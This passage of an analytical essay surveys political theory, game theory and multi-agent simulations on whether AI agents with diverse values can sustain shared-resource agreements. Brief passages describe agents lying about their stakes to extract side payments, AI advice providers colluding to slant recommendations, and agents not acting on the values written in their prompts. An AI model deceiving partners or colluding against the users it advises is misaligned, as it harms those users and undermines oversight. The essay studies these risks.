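Madison's argument that a larger society is less likely to produce a hostile majority works only if the agents come by their aims independently. Suppose each agent has a 40% chance of wanting to take the whole river for its own kind of user. If their aims are independent, the chance that a majority wants this is 35% in a group of three but about 2% in a group of 101, because the share who want it in a large group is rarely far from 40%. If all 101 agents run on one model and share its leanings, either all of them want the river or none do. The chance of a hostile majority is then 40%, and adding more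 copies doesn't reduce it.

Madison also relied on the difficulty of organising a large majority even where one exists. This difficulty was a reasonable safeguard when messages travelled by horse, but it is much less reliable among agents that can message one another with almost no effort.

His remedy blocks good measures as effectively as bad ones. If the 40% applied instead to support for a fishing limit that would save the stock, the larger group would almost never pass the limit.

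### Losers who may win later

In "Pluralism and Social Choice" (1983), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that a society with many crossing disagreements will have unstable, cycling majorities, and that this instability makes its political system more stable. "Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice" (Miller 1992) sets out the reasoning more formally.

Part of the argument concerns how victories are distributed. Suppose a group votes on two issues, and 60% of the agents are on the winning side of each. The same agents may win both times, or agents' views on one issue may be unrelated to their views on the other.

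| Issues won | Opinions line up | Opinions cross |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% of agents | 36% |
| One | 0% | 48% |
| Neither | 40% | 16% |

The average agent wins 60% of the time whether opinions on different issues line up or cross. Miller shows that this average never depends on how opinions line up, though the distribution of wins does. With five issues, 40% of agents lose every time if opinions line up, but only 1% do if they cross. Miller accepts that distributing satisfaction equally may not help much if everyone's satisfaction is low.

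A group whose votes produce a cycle also has no permanent losers. If an agent were on the losing side of every possible vote, the group's ranking would be that agent's ranking in reverse, and it would have no cycles because an agent's own ranking has none. When there is a cycle, today's losers can hope to break up the winning majority and come back, so they have a reason to keep "playing the game". Some groups without cycles have no permanent losers either.

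An agent that loses will stay in the group only if it puts enough value on the chance of winning later. Suppose an agent scores 1 point in each round that the river serves its first choice and 0 otherwise, each of the three uses is equally likely in future rounds, and the agent could get 0.2 points a round by leaving. An agent that has just lost does better to stay only if it values next round's points at more than 60% of this round's. Less patient agents will leave, and so will agents that can see they will never get a turn. If a dam permanently blocks the fish from their spawning grounds, for example, B has no reason to wait. Miller's argument is therefore much stronger for decisions that a later majority can reverse, and a decision that exhausts a resource usually can't be reversed. Even when reversal is possible, a group that keeps converting its river from irrigation to turbines and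 back will waste a great deal.

### Unstable decisions in a stable system

McKelvey and Miller can both be right because they are describing different things. Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish six kinds of stability that writers on voting tend to mix up. Here is each one applied to the river:

| Kind of stability | What it would mean for the river |
|---|---|
| Global preference | One use beats every other possible use |
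| Choice set | One use beats the others on which the agents actually vote |
| Riker-move | Nobody can reverse the result by raising a new issue |
| Stochastic predictability | An observer can predict roughly which results are likely |
| Outcome | The agents accept a result after the vote, including those who opposed it |
| System | The agents go on accepting this way of making decisions |

McKelvey showed that groups usually lack global preference stability, and Miller argues that this promotes system stability. A group's preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, yet the group can keep the option it chose for years and never consider giving up voting.

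Grofman and Uhlaner also offer a reason why people accept results they dislike. People have preferences about how a group decides, which the two call meta-preferences. They may want a fair procedure, want to honour commitments, or want to avoid causing conflict. This matters to designers of AI groups because agents could differ widely in what they want for the river and still share a strong preference for abiding by votes. A study that measured only their views about the river would miss the shared preference that led them to accept the results.

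### Rules that hold a decision in place

Rules can also stabilise a decision that preferences alone would not. Suppose the three agents face two questions: whether to build a dam, and whether to ban nets. A wants both. B wants the ban but opposes the dam, and cares more about the dam. C wants the dam but opposes the ban, and cares more about the ban. (Miller gives an example with this structure.)

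Each proposal has a two-to-one majority, so the group adopts both. B and C can then propose a package that scraps both. Each gives up the decision it likes to get rid of the one it hates, and their two votes are enough to pass the package. Next, A and C vote to bring back the dam, and A and B vote to bring back the ban, so both proposals are in force again.

If the agents may change only one thing at a time, B's attempt to scrap the dam fails, and so does C's attempt to scrap the ban. Both stay, although nobody's values have changed and a majority still favours scrapping the two together. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, analysed voting on one dimension at a time as a way to avoid McKelvey's chaos. Shepsle and Weingast (1981) developed the idea under the name "structure-induced equilibrium", with legislatures as the main example.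 Committees with separate subjects, bans on unrelated amendments, and a final vote between the proposal and the existing policy all limit which options can be put to a vote against each other.

This kind of agenda control makes outcomes stable, but not necessarily fair or wise. In this example, A gets everything it wants, even though B and C, a majority, would both prefer the package. Riker objected that people who lose under a rule will try to change it, so the instability moves from the outcomes to the choice of rules. B and C could vote to allow packages. If they don't, they may value the rule for other reasons or fear what else the group might do without it.

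### Agents with a veto

Some rules let a single agent block any change. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls such agents veto players, and argues that policy becomes harder to change as their number grows and as their preferences diverge.

Suppose two agents jointly set a policy between 0 and 1, and both must agree to any change. One favours 0.2 and the other 0.8. If the policy is at 0.7, the first agent wants to lower it and the second wants to raise it, so it stays at 0.7. The same is true of every policy between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of the possible policies. Policies outside that range don't last, because both agents would gain by moving them inwards. If the agents instead favour 0.45 and 0.55, only 10% of the possible policies are stable. The average preference is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to how far apart the agents' preferences are.

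Adding a third veto player at 0.5 to the pair at 0.2 and 0.8 changes nothing, because one of the pair already blocks anything the third would block. Under unanimity, the two most extreme agents determine the result. If the same three agents decide by majority vote instead, their values are just as diverse, but the policy can move to 0.5 from any starting point and stay there.

A veto can protect a bad starting policy as well as a good one. Suppose the policy sets the share of a lake's fish that boats may catch each season, and the remaining fish then double, up to a full stock. A catch of 0.5 keeps a full lake full. At 0.7, the stock shrinks by 40% a season, and only 8% is left after five seasons. Two agents who prefer catches of 0.2 and 0.8 are stuck with 0.7, because any change would make one of them worse off, unless one can pay the other to agree. Agents who prefer 0.45 and 0.55 would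 both vote for a lower catch. Any policy that they would not both later vote to change lies between 0.45 and 0.55, where the stock either holds or shrinks by at most 10% a season.

Even if the agents change their minds as the fish disappear, they may not agree until late. If the agent at 0.8 lowers its preferred catch by 0.02 each season, it refuses every cut until it reaches 0.7, which takes five seasons and leaves the lake at 8%.

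The same two agents would have protected a healthy lake if they had started at 0.4, because the agent at 0.2 would have vetoed every increase. Value diversity under a veto rule preserves whatever policy the agents inherit. Tsebelis warns, in roughly the reverse of Miller's argument, that a policy nobody can change may put pressure on the government or the regime itself.

### Polarisation

Madison's many factions and a pair of deadlocked camps can look equally diverse if the only measure is how far apart two members typically are. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, two economists, proposed a measure of polarisation in 1994 to tell such groups apart. For every ordered pair of camps i and j, with population shares πᵢ and πⱼ and positions yᵢ and yⱼ, they add up

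πᵢ^(1+α) × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The distance represents how alienated the members of one camp feel from the other. The extra power α represents identification, the idea that people feel and act on their hostility more strongly when many others share their position. At α = 0, identification has no effect and the formula gives the average gap between two randomly chosen members.

If two equal camps at opposite ends of a line of length 1 are replaced by four equal camps spaced evenly along it, the polarisation score falls only from 0.50 to 0.42 at α = 0, but by more than half, from 0.25 to 0.10, at α = 1. Spreading the four camps over a line of length 1.2 restores the average gap to 0.50, the same as for the two camps, but raises the α = 1 score only to 0.125. A group can therefore be half as polarised as another with the same average gap in values.

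In later work, Esteban and Ray modelled groups that spend effort fighting over a prize. When every member of the winning camp enjoys the whole prize, as with control of the law or the decision to have no dam, polarisation predicts the level of conflict. When the winners have to divide the prize, as with water or money, members of a small camp each get more if they win. The better predictor is then fractionalisation, the chance that two random members of the population belong to different camps, which is 0.5 for two equal camps and 0.75 for four. Splitting two large camps into smaller ones should therefore reduce conflict over the dam but increase conflict over shares of the water.

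In a 2012 study with Laura Mayoral, they compared countries and found that both measures of ethnic division were associated with more civil conflict. The comparison is correlational, and ethnic groups differ in wealth, history and power as well as in values, so it only indirectly supports a claim about values. It is still evidence against treating "diversity" as a single quantity that either causes or prevents conflict.

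### Different reasons for the same rule

Agents that disagree about almost everything may still all support one rule. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such support is stable. John Rawls held that citizens of a just society must be able to trust one another to follow its basic terms even when breaking them would benefit them. His solution was public reason, in which citizens show their commitment to those terms by defending fundamental laws with reasons that others can share.

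*Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier, 2010) describes two ways to justify a rule to everybody. Consensus counts only reasons that people share, while convergence lets each person support the rule for their own reasons, including religious ones that others reject. In *The Fragility of Consensus* (2013), Thrasher and Vallier argue that Rawls's form of assurance is fragile because it depends on more agreement than modern democracies have. They propose an indirect alternative that they think is much more robust, and cite experiments in its support.

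Varied motives could help partly because they're unlikely to fail together. This protects a rule that can tolerate a few defectors, but variety endangers a rule that needs everyone's support, because any one motive might fail. Suppose ten agents keep to a fishing quota, and any agent's reason for doing so has a 10% chance of collapsing. If they all share one reason, such as trust in a particular estimate of the stock, the quota has a 10% chance of losing all its support at once. If their reasons are independent and the quota needs only six supporters, its chance of failing is about 0.2%. If it needs all ten, that chance rises to 65%.

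Fryfogle (2018), in *The Fragility of Convergence*, argues that the deep pluralism that troubles convergence theorists also undermines the assurance they offer. This worry is serious because it is harder to predict whether a neighbour will keep a rule when you can't follow their reasons for keeping it. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* instead defends a version of Rawls's model in which the problem can be solved if citizens reason as members of a community.

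*Political Stability in the Open Society* (Thrasher and Vallier, 2018) argues that constitutional rules should be steady enough for people to experiment safely, while the laws and institutions beneath them keep changing. As in Miller's account, the system can last even if individual decisions change.

### Conventions among AI agents that keep disagreeing

Leibo and colleagues (2025) apply this line of thought to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and would rather have AI systems learn what counts as appropriate in each setting, which may differ between communities. By contrast, much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, looks for a set of values on which everyone could eventually agree.

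Some political economists argue that cooperation becomes more stable when individuals consistently follow shared ideas of what is appropriate. Such conventions discourage actions that start conflicts and help to settle the conflicts that still occur. For example, two boat owners might fish a lake on alternate days. If both would catch little when the lake is crowded, neither gains by going out on the other's day, even if one fishes to feed a family and the other for sport.

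Leibo and colleagues are making an argument about how societies work. They don't test it by giving agents different values and observing what happens. Their argument also allows norms to vary only if the ways of learning them, adapting them and resolving disputes work across the whole society. And a convention for sharing a resource doesn't by itself protect it, since two boats that take turns fishing a lake can still empty it.

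### Competition among misaligned AI models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can get good advice from several AI models even when none is quite aligned with the user's values, as long as those values lie within the range that the models span.

Their example is a doctor who consults models about which drug to prescribe. Every model values patients' recovery, but each also favours its sponsor's drugs. Say there are two drugs and two models, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug, and each model adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's drug. Averaging the models adds 0.15 to both drugs, which doesn't affect the choice between them. The doctor's values therefore match the average of the models' values, even though neither model shares them.

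In general, the condition is that some weighted average of the models' utility functions, possibly shifted by a constant, is within ε of the user's. A utility function gives an agent's payoff from each outcome, here from 0 to 1. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the models' utility functions.

In the game, each provider fixes how its model will converse, knowing that the user will see this and respond as well as possible. The user then talks to the models and acts, and the providers care only about that action. Collina and colleagues prove that if one fully honest model could teach the user the best action, then in any equilibrium among the providers the user loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned model. In a variant where the user tests all the models and then picks only one, the guarantee holds without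 that condition.

The proof is by contradiction. If the user were doing worse than the guarantee allows, any provider could switch to the conversation that a perfectly aligned model would choose, and the user would gain the same amount whichever provider switched. The user's utility is nearly a weighted average of the providers' utilities, so if it rises by more than 2ε, at least one provider's utility must rise too. That provider would gain by switching, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

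Coverage matters more than the number of models. If there is a third drug whose maker sponsors no model, the closest average puts 0.15 on each sponsored drug and nothing on the third. This makes ε 0.075 and allows a loss of up to 0.15. If all the models are biased in the same direction, the user may fall well outside the range they cover, and adding more such models won't help.

Diversity is useful here because developers can't reliably match a model's values to the user's, and models that err in different directions can check one another. The result doesn't justify preferring diversity in general. If the average of the models' values already matches the user's, a uniform group with that average would be perfectly aligned and would need no competition.

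Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible. They used a language model's judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios in place of a user's, and made 100 imperfect copies of the model by rewording its prompt. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. With films, where real viewers' average ratings stood in for the user's, the reduction was 71% to 75%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single model. On American opinion polls, weighted combinations of nine models also came closer to individual respondents than any one model.

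These figures are encouraging but don't establish the condition. The theorem limits the largest error over all outcomes, while the tests measure average squared error, which can be small even if a few outcomes are badly wrong. Collina and colleagues also calculate how many models would suffice if each were an independent, unbiased attempt to match the user's values. With ten actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula gives 415 models for a 95% chance of getting ε down to 0.1. This bound is conservative, and far fewer models may be enough if the weights are chosen well, but today's market has only a handful of leading developers. Their models also aren't necessarily independent. Xu and colleagues found that mixing models added little diversity, which suggests that shared leanings could be common.

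In equilibria computed for small versions of the game, with five or six models at most, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second model was enough to bring a significant improvement.

An equilibrium rules out only gains that a provider could make alone. Two providers might still do better by slanting their advice together, much as the patient pricing agents kept their prices up, and the theorem does not rule that out. It also covers only a single user with fixed values who draws the right conclusions from all of the models' advice. Collina and colleagues acknowledge these limits on the user and suggest extending the work to users who differ. That extension is essential for a shared resource. Even if every fishing boat's adviser serves its own captain perfectly, the captains are still selfish, and competition among the advisers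 would only help each captain catch more.

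## Models of environmental agreements between unlike parties

Veto players can hold a policy in place only if everyone accepts the rules that give them a veto. Countries have no such rules for climate policy. Any country can refuse to sign a climate treaty or leave it later, and no court can make it return. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. AI agents that work for different owners may be in the same position, since no one is in charge of them all. Environmental economists have calculated which agreements can last under these conditions, and whether it helps if the parties care about the problem to different degrees.

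### How to test an agreement

Suppose several parties can each cut their own pollution, and all of them benefit from every cut. Party i's payoff is

bᵢQ − qᵢ²/2

where qᵢ is its own cut and Q is the total. Its stake, bᵢ, is how much it gains from each unit that anyone cuts. The second term is the cost of its own cuts, which rises as it goes on: once a party has cut 5 units, one more costs it about 5.

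A party acting alone keeps cutting until another unit would cost more than its stake, so it cuts by bᵢ units. The members of an agreement maximise their joint payoff, so each cuts by the sum of all members' stakes.

A country's stake depends on how exposed it is to the damage and how much it cares about that damage. Only the second is a value, but the model does not distinguish between the two. An AI agent's stake could depend entirely on the values its developer or operator gave it.

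In an example with four parties, each has a stake of 2.5, which is its benefit from each unit of pollution cut by any party. If all four sign, each cuts 10, for a total of 40. Each gains 100 from the cleaner air and spends 50, which leaves 50. If one party leaves, it cuts only 2.5, and the other three cut 7.5 each because they no longer take its interests into account. The total falls to 25. The party that left gains 62.5 and spends 3.1, which leaves 59.4. This is more than the 50 it had as a member, so the agreement of four fails.

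The three remaining members get 34.4 each. If another left, it would also get 34.4, so it has no reason to leave, and the agreement settles at three members. In general, when k members each have a stake of b, leaving changes a member's payoff by b²(k − 1)(k − 3)/2. This is positive for any k above three, so no larger agreement lasts, however many parties share the problem.

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, worked through a version with ten identical countries. Their combined net benefit is 38,000 without an agreement, 57,200 with the three members the model allows, and 200,000 if all ten cooperate. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion from two models, one of them a repeated game. Other payoff formulas can produce bigger agreements, but in Barrett's examples an agreement among many countries lasts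 only where cooperation would achieve little. Karp and Simon (2012) dispute how general this is. They find conditions under which large agreements can last even when cooperation would achieve a lot, and argue that the pessimistic consensus came from the particular formulas economists had used.

The test also assumes that when one member leaves, the others carry on without it. If the whole agreement collapsed instead, a party that left the group of four would get only 21.9, so all four would stay. But the threat to collapse isn't credible, because the remaining three would each get 34.4 by continuing. Vosooghi instead assumes that countries foresee how others will respond to their membership decisions. Much larger agreements can then last, and their number and size don't depend on certain kinds of difference between the countries.

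### The same total stake, divided unevenly

If one party instead has a stake of 7 and the other three have a stake of 1 each, the total stays at 10 and the average at 2.5, so only the spread changes.

If all four sign, each again cuts 10 at a cost of 50. The large party gains 280 from the total cut of 40, which leaves it with 230. Each small party gains 40, which leaves it with −10.

If the large party leaves, it cuts 7 and the others cut 3 each, for a total of 16. The large party then gets 112 minus 24.5, or 87.5. If a small party leaves instead, it cuts 1 and the other three cut 9 each, for a total of 28. That small party then gets 28 minus 0.5, or 27.5.

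| | Payoff if it stays | Payoff if it leaves | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large party | 230 | 87.5 | 142.5 |
| Each small party | −10 | 27.5 | −37.5 |

The small parties will stay in the agreement only if they receive at least 37.5 each, or 112.5 in total. The large party gains 142.5 from keeping the agreement, so it can pay them and still gain 30. Economists call these transfers side payments. Four equal parties can't use them this way, because each would need compensation and none would have a surplus to provide it.

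Without side payments, the three small parties leave the agreement. They also can't form a lasting agreement of their own if membership is open, because the large party would want to join and the small parties would then want to leave again.

| Stakes | Side payments | Lasting agreement | Total cut | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | Allowed or not | Three members | 25 | 162.5 |
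| 7, 1, 1, 1 | Not allowed | None | 10 | 74 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | Allowed | All four | 40 | 200 |

In this model, an increase in value diversity destroys the agreement if the parties cannot pay one another, but brings all of them into it if they can. The stable outcome with payments also maximises the parties' total payoff and leaves each of them better off than with no agreement.

### How uneven the stakes have to be

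Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-Paradox of Cooperation*, derive the general condition. Let B be the members' total stake. If k members cooperate, their joint payoff is kB²/2, leaving aside what they gain from outsiders' cuts, which are the same in either case. A member that leaves gets

(k − 1)bᵢB − (k − 3/2)bᵢ²

Adding this up over all the members gives (k − 1)B² − (k − 3/2)Σbᵢ², which is the least that the agreement must be able to pay them. The joint payoff covers it if

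Σ(bᵢ/B)² ≥ (k − 2)/(2k − 3)

The left side is the sum of the members' squared shares of the total stake. Regulators use the same measure to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. For four members, the sum must be at least 0.4. Equal stakes give 0.25 and fail, while stakes of (7, 1, 1, 1) give 0.52 and pass.

Smaller differences in stakes have much less effect. With stakes of (4, 2, 2, 2), the sum of squared shares is 0.28, which is too low for the agreement of four to hold. If the three small parties have equal stakes, the large one needs about 5.9 of the total of 10 before all four will stay.

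As the number of members grows, the threshold for the sum of squared stake shares rises towards 0.5. One party with 71% of the total stake is enough to exceed it at any group size, as are two with 65% and 30%. But if a hundred parties have stakes spread evenly from zero to twice the average, the sum is only about 0.013. Although this group is diverse by most measures, its full agreement would fail badly. Having one or two members who care far more than everyone else combined helps a large group's agreement hold.

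Agreements of this kind also depend heavily on one party's values. If the large party's stake fell from 7 to 4, the sum would drop to 0.39 and the full agreement would no longer hold.

Finus and McGinty explain why unequal stakes help. Without an agreement, the party with a stake of 7 makes some very expensive cuts, while its neighbours each stop after one cheap unit. Together they spend 26 to cut 10 units, which would cost only 12.5 if they split the cuts equally. An agreement captures this saving for its members alone, while outsiders get the cleaner air for free. Equal parties split the cuts equally even without an agreement, so they have no such saving to make.

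The subtitle of Finus and McGinty (2019) was originally "Diversity Pays!" but became "Diversity may pay!" in the journal version, which fits the results better. Results for other kinds of public good are less encouraging. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* looks at goods whose level depends on the smallest contribution, as when the lowest section of a dyke determines whether a town floods. It reports that differences between the parties can again make a full agreement stable if side payments are possible, but that the differences that help stability tend to occur where there is little to gain from cooperating.

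### What the payments require

A party that cares a great deal about the climate still needs something the others want in exchange for their cooperation. The model measures everything in one unit and assumes that the large party can transfer 112.5 units, but about four-fifths of that party's payoff before any transfer comes from cleaner air, which it can't pass on. A poor country with a stake of 7 may be unable to pay. AI agents might compensate one another with money, computing time or unused quota, if their owners allowed it.

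The simulation in *Side payments* suggests that one or two large emitters could start a climate club that grows, through payments to new members, to cover a substantial share of global emissions, provided the worldwide benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three times the costs. The payments would total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is large but not absurd for countries. Clubs grow larger if new members help pay later ones, and somewhat smaller if fairness limits who may receive money. The result depends on large differences between countries, including many besides differences in values.

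When parties can't pay each other, differences in stakes alone make agreements smaller. Finus and McGinty show that among parties with equal costs, the only agreement of three or more members that can last is one of exactly three with identical stakes. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) reach a similar result with a model in which each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. They find that any stable agreement between two types of country with different sensitivity to pollution is very small. Even threatening to end all cooperation if a party leaves doesn't necessarily keep it in. In the (7, 1, 1, 1) group, a small party gets −10 inside the full agreement and 9.5 with no agreement, so it would still leave.

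Finus and McGinty found one exception, an example with ten parties in which a full agreement lasts without payments and raises the total payoff by 51%. Two of the parties hold 84% of the total stake and can cut pollution over a thousand times more cheaply than the other eight. These two do 99.7% of the cutting, so the others have little reason to leave, and the agreement is in effect a deal between two parties. The result also depends on differences in cost, not only in values. For the climate, Finus and McGinty expect the opposite pattern. Industrialised countries tend to care more but face steeper costs, while developing countries could cut more cheaply but give the problem less priority. Agreements between them would need payments.

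### Parties that hide how much they care

Side payments give parties a reason to pretend that they care less than they do. If the (7, 1, 1, 1) group pays each member what it could get by leaving, plus an equal share of the remaining 30, each small party gets 35 and the large party gets 95.

If nobody can observe anyone else's stake, a small party can gain by claiming that its own is zero. The group then agrees on smaller cuts, because the stakes appear to add up to 9, but it also pays that party more for cutting, and the party's true payoff rises from 35 to 47.6. The other two small parties have the same incentive. If all three claim a stake of zero, everyone cuts 7 instead of 10, and the total cut falls from 40 to 28. Each small party then gets 46.4, and the large party gets 42.9.

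The agreement now depends on deceiving the large party, which a count of signatures would not show because all four are still members. If the large party discovered the deception, it could leave and get 87.5, provided the other three maintained an agreement among themselves.

This problem arises because the parties' values might differ. If agents are known to be identical, none of them can credibly claim to care less than the rest. A mixed group that relies on payments needs some way to check what its members want. For software agents, that might mean inspecting their prompts, although agents don't always act on the values written there.

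### Parties that want opposite things

In the models so far, all the parties want less pollution, but parties might also disagree about whether a change is good or bad. Some countries could welcome an attempt to cool the planet artificially, for example, while others might fear the effect on their rainfall. Ansink and Weikard (2023), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, find that such a dispute can make a full agreement easier to sustain.

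Ansink and Weikard's model resembles the earlier example of two agents who pumped water into and out of the same lake. Suppose four agents prefer levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres above normal. Each loses half the square of the gap between the actual level and its preferred one, plus half the square of the amount it pumps. Without an agreement, the first pumps out 1, the second does nothing, and the other two pump in 1 and 2, so the level is 2. If all four cooperate, each pumps in 0.59 and the level is 2.35. With the constants used in the model, cooperation raises the total payoff from −2 to 0.76. The payoffs each agent would get by being the only one to leave add up to −3.19, so the agreement can easily pay each of them enough to stay.

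Leaving is unattractive because the others keep changing the level without regard for the agent that left. An outsider who wants a lower level has to pump against three cooperating neighbours. The agents with the most extreme preferences therefore gain most from staying, while a moderate is tempted to leave. Without side payments, the agent that prefers a level of 2 would get 0.87 by leaving and 0.76 by staying, so this agreement needs payments too.

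Ansink and Weikard prove that, with payments, the full agreement is stable for any group of three or more unless its members want nearly the same thing. How similar their preferences can be before the agreement fails depends on the average as well as the spread. Three agents who prefer water levels of 1, 2 and 3 can sustain a full agreement, but three who prefer 5, 6 and 7 can't, although their preferences are just as far apart. Everyone in the second group wants the water much higher, so each is tempted to leave the pumping to the others.

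These results assume that every agent pays the same for the same effort. Ansink and Weikard simulate agreements in which one agent's costs differ from the others'. They find that a low-cost member often makes the agreement more stable, but that differences in what the agents want affect stability more.

### Simulated climate negotiations

The models above are simple enough to solve by hand. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more detailed simulator, RICE-N, in which learning agents represent regions of the world. Every five years or so, each region decides how much to save, how much to spend on cutting emissions, what to trade and which tariffs to impose. The regions can negotiate before making these decisions. Emissions raise the temperature, which damages every region's economy.

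RICE-N lets researchers vary the rules of negotiation. They can leave negotiation out, or have agreements restrict what a region can do afterwards, for instance by removing every option that would cut emissions by less than 20%. Regions can refuse to sign such an agreement but can't break one they have signed, so these agreements don't test whether regions would comply voluntarily. Zhang, Williams and colleagues regard non-binding agreements as more realistic. Regions would then see which others had kept their promises, and could learn to punish or avoid dealing with those that hadn't.

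The regions in RICE-N are fictitious, though the researchers fitted the model to real data. They differ in population, capital, technology and the carbon intensity of their economies, so they have different stakes in the climate. But each one learns to increase the benefit it gets from its own consumption, which means they don't differ in values in the sense used here. RICE-N can therefore show how a negotiating rule works among unequal, self-interested regions. To study value diversity, an experimenter would have to change the rewards, for example by making some regions' rewards depend partly on the others' consumption while keeping the average concern for others fixed.

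### Language models that build the game

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, varied their agents' concern for others. They simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, over 100 years. Each household decides how many fields to irrigate, and those upstream take their water first. The remaining water flows into a lake where the households can fish.

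In one version, language models played the farmers directly. In another, a language model used a written description of the river to identify two games the farmers were playing, one between neighbours over water and one among all the households over fish. Language models then chose the farmers' moves. In a third, an expert wrote more detailed payoffs for these games and a conventional program calculated the equilibrium.

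Shi and colleagues used prompts to make the language-model farmers self-interested, balanced or altruistic. Altruistic prompts usually helped the poorest household but didn't keep it out of debt. When DeepSeek-R1 played the farmers directly, the poorest household owed 7,133 at the end under self-interested prompts and 1,204 under altruistic ones. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across models, but when gpt-oss-20b played the games that a language model had constructed, the poorest household owed 895 with self-interested farmers and 3,122 with altruistic ones.

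In the expert's version, each household's payoff could include a charge that rose with its own water use and its neighbour's. Shi and colleagues treat this charge both as a tax and as a measure of how much a household considers the harm it does to others.

| Charge | Poorest household in year 100 | Richest household in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −246 | 3,310 |
| 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 |
| 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 |

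With no charge, every household except the three furthest upstream was in debt within ten years. With either charge, all nine kept both farming and fishing. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing payoffs works better than changing prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the expert's version also replaced the language models with a program that solves the game. Some of the failures in the second version came from poor play. Farmers who had chosen "low" irrigation never considered planting nothing, and kept paying for fields they couldn't water.

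In every reported run, all the households shared one prompt or one rate of charge. The experiments therefore varied the average concern for others but not how much it differed between households, so we can't infer from them how four altruists and five self-interested farmers would manage the river. Shi and colleagues also didn't test whether the households would accept the charge voluntarily. With a charge of 0.25, even the poorest household finished richer than the richest one did without it, so all nine would have reason to vote for it. But an upstream household might do better still if everyone else paid and it did not, and the same temptation limits an agreement between equal parties to three members.

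## Simulations of learning agents with different motives

The nine farming households on the Amu Darya were all assumed to have the same level of concern for one another. Researchers who work with reinforcement learners can easily drop that assumption by giving each agent a different reward.

### Concern for others as an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person likes to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express it as an angle. An agent at 0° cares only about its own reward, an agent at 90° only about the others' average reward, and an agent at 45° about both equally. An agent with a negative angle is competitive and prefers the others to do badly.

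Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, turn the angle θ into a reward directly:

own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ

If an agent picks 10 apples while the others average 2, this comes to 10 at 0°, 8.5 at 45° and 2 at 90°. At −15° it comes to 9.1, and it would rise if the others had fewer apples.

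The earlier paper *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses the angle as a target. Each agent receives its own reward minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the angle it prefers and the actual angle, which is about 11° when the agent has 10 apples and the others average 2. The same angle can therefore represent different values in the two papers. At 45°, Madhushani and colleagues' formula rewards a high sum of the agent's own amount and the others' average, however unevenly it is divided, while McKee and colleagues' formula penalises any uneven split.

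### A harvest and a dirty river

McKee and colleagues trained their agents on two five-player games. In the harvesting game, the agents collect apples from scattered patches. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. Each agent gains by taking that last apple, but the group does better if everyone leaves it. In the river game, apples grow only while a nearby river stays clean, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it.

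The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, 16 at each of five average angles. Equality in the table runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

| Average angle | Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | River: total reward | River: equality |
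|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Uniform | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 15° | Mixed | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 30° | Mixed | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 45° | Uniform | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 45° | Mixed | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 60° | Mixed | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| 75° | Mixed | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| 90° | Uniform | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The uniform altruists collected the most apples in the harvesting game but divided them very unevenly. Although every altruist wanted the others to have the apples, some still had to pick them. Most worked for the group's benefit, and a few specialised in collecting the reward.

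A high total can hide unequal rewards, so McKee and colleagues preferred to compare populations by median reward. Mixed populations had a higher median than uniform ones in both the harvesting game (27.8 against 15.8) and the river game (14.4 against 4.2). They conclude that mixed populations outperform uniform ones when equality counts.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The uniform and mixed populations each have an average angle of 45° when pooled, but a third of the uniform populations are pure altruists with very lopsided rewards and another third are purely selfish. The mixed populations may have done better only because none of them had an average that extreme. Only the two rows at 45° match uniform and mixed populations with the same average. In those rows, the mixed populations collected 98 more points in the harvesting game, but their totals had a standard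 deviation of 236, and the uniform group had only four populations. In the river game, both kinds of population got almost nothing, and the mixed ones shared it less equally.

Mixed populations with an average of 75° earned 1,939 in the river game, the most striking figure in the table. McKee and colleagues didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so it is unclear whether the mixture produced this result or 75° is simply a good angle for that game.

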